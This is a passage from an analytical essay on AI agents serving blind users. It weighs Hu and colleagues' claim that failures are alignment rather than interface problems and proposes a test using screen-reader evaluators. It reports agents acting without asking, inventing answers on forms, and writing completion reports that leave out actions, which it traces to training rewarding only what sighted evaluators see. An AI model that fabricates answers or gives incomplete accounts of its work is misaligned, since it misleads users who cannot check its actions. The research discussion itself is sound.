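The reply is strongest for choices that depend on the user's preferences, which even the best agents in recent benchmarks often failed to ask about. It is weaker as a prediction that better models can't solve these problems. A more capable agent might infer that its user relies on a screen reader and describe the subscription without special instructions. The 778 examples can't resolve this because they show what researchers have worked on, not how often agents fail or whether newer ones fail less.

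Hu and colleagues argue that many failures begin before anything reaches the interface, when an agent acts without enough evidence or decides not to ask. They are answering the objection that "It is not an AI, but a HCI problem." HCI (human–computer interaction) is the study of how people use computers, so the objection implies that blind users need better interfaces and the agent can stay as it is.

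This reply is convincing for some failures but not others. One way to separate them is to ask which would remain if the user's screen reader could present everything on the agent's screen and every message the agent wrote. That access would fix Operator's unreadable stream and buttons with no labels. It would not make an agent pause over three equally cheap flavours, or stop it from inventing an answer on a form.

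Hu and colleagues propose a design framework but have not yet tested whether it makes agents safer. The model by Lang and colleagues suggests a more specific reason to treat accessibility as part of alignment. Training rewards what evaluators can observe. A sighted evaluator who sees the ticked box may not mind if the completion report leaves it out, so training does little to teach the agent to mention it. Developers could test this by having some evaluators view the screen while others judge the same work with only a screen reader, then comparing the reports written by agents trained on each group's feedback.
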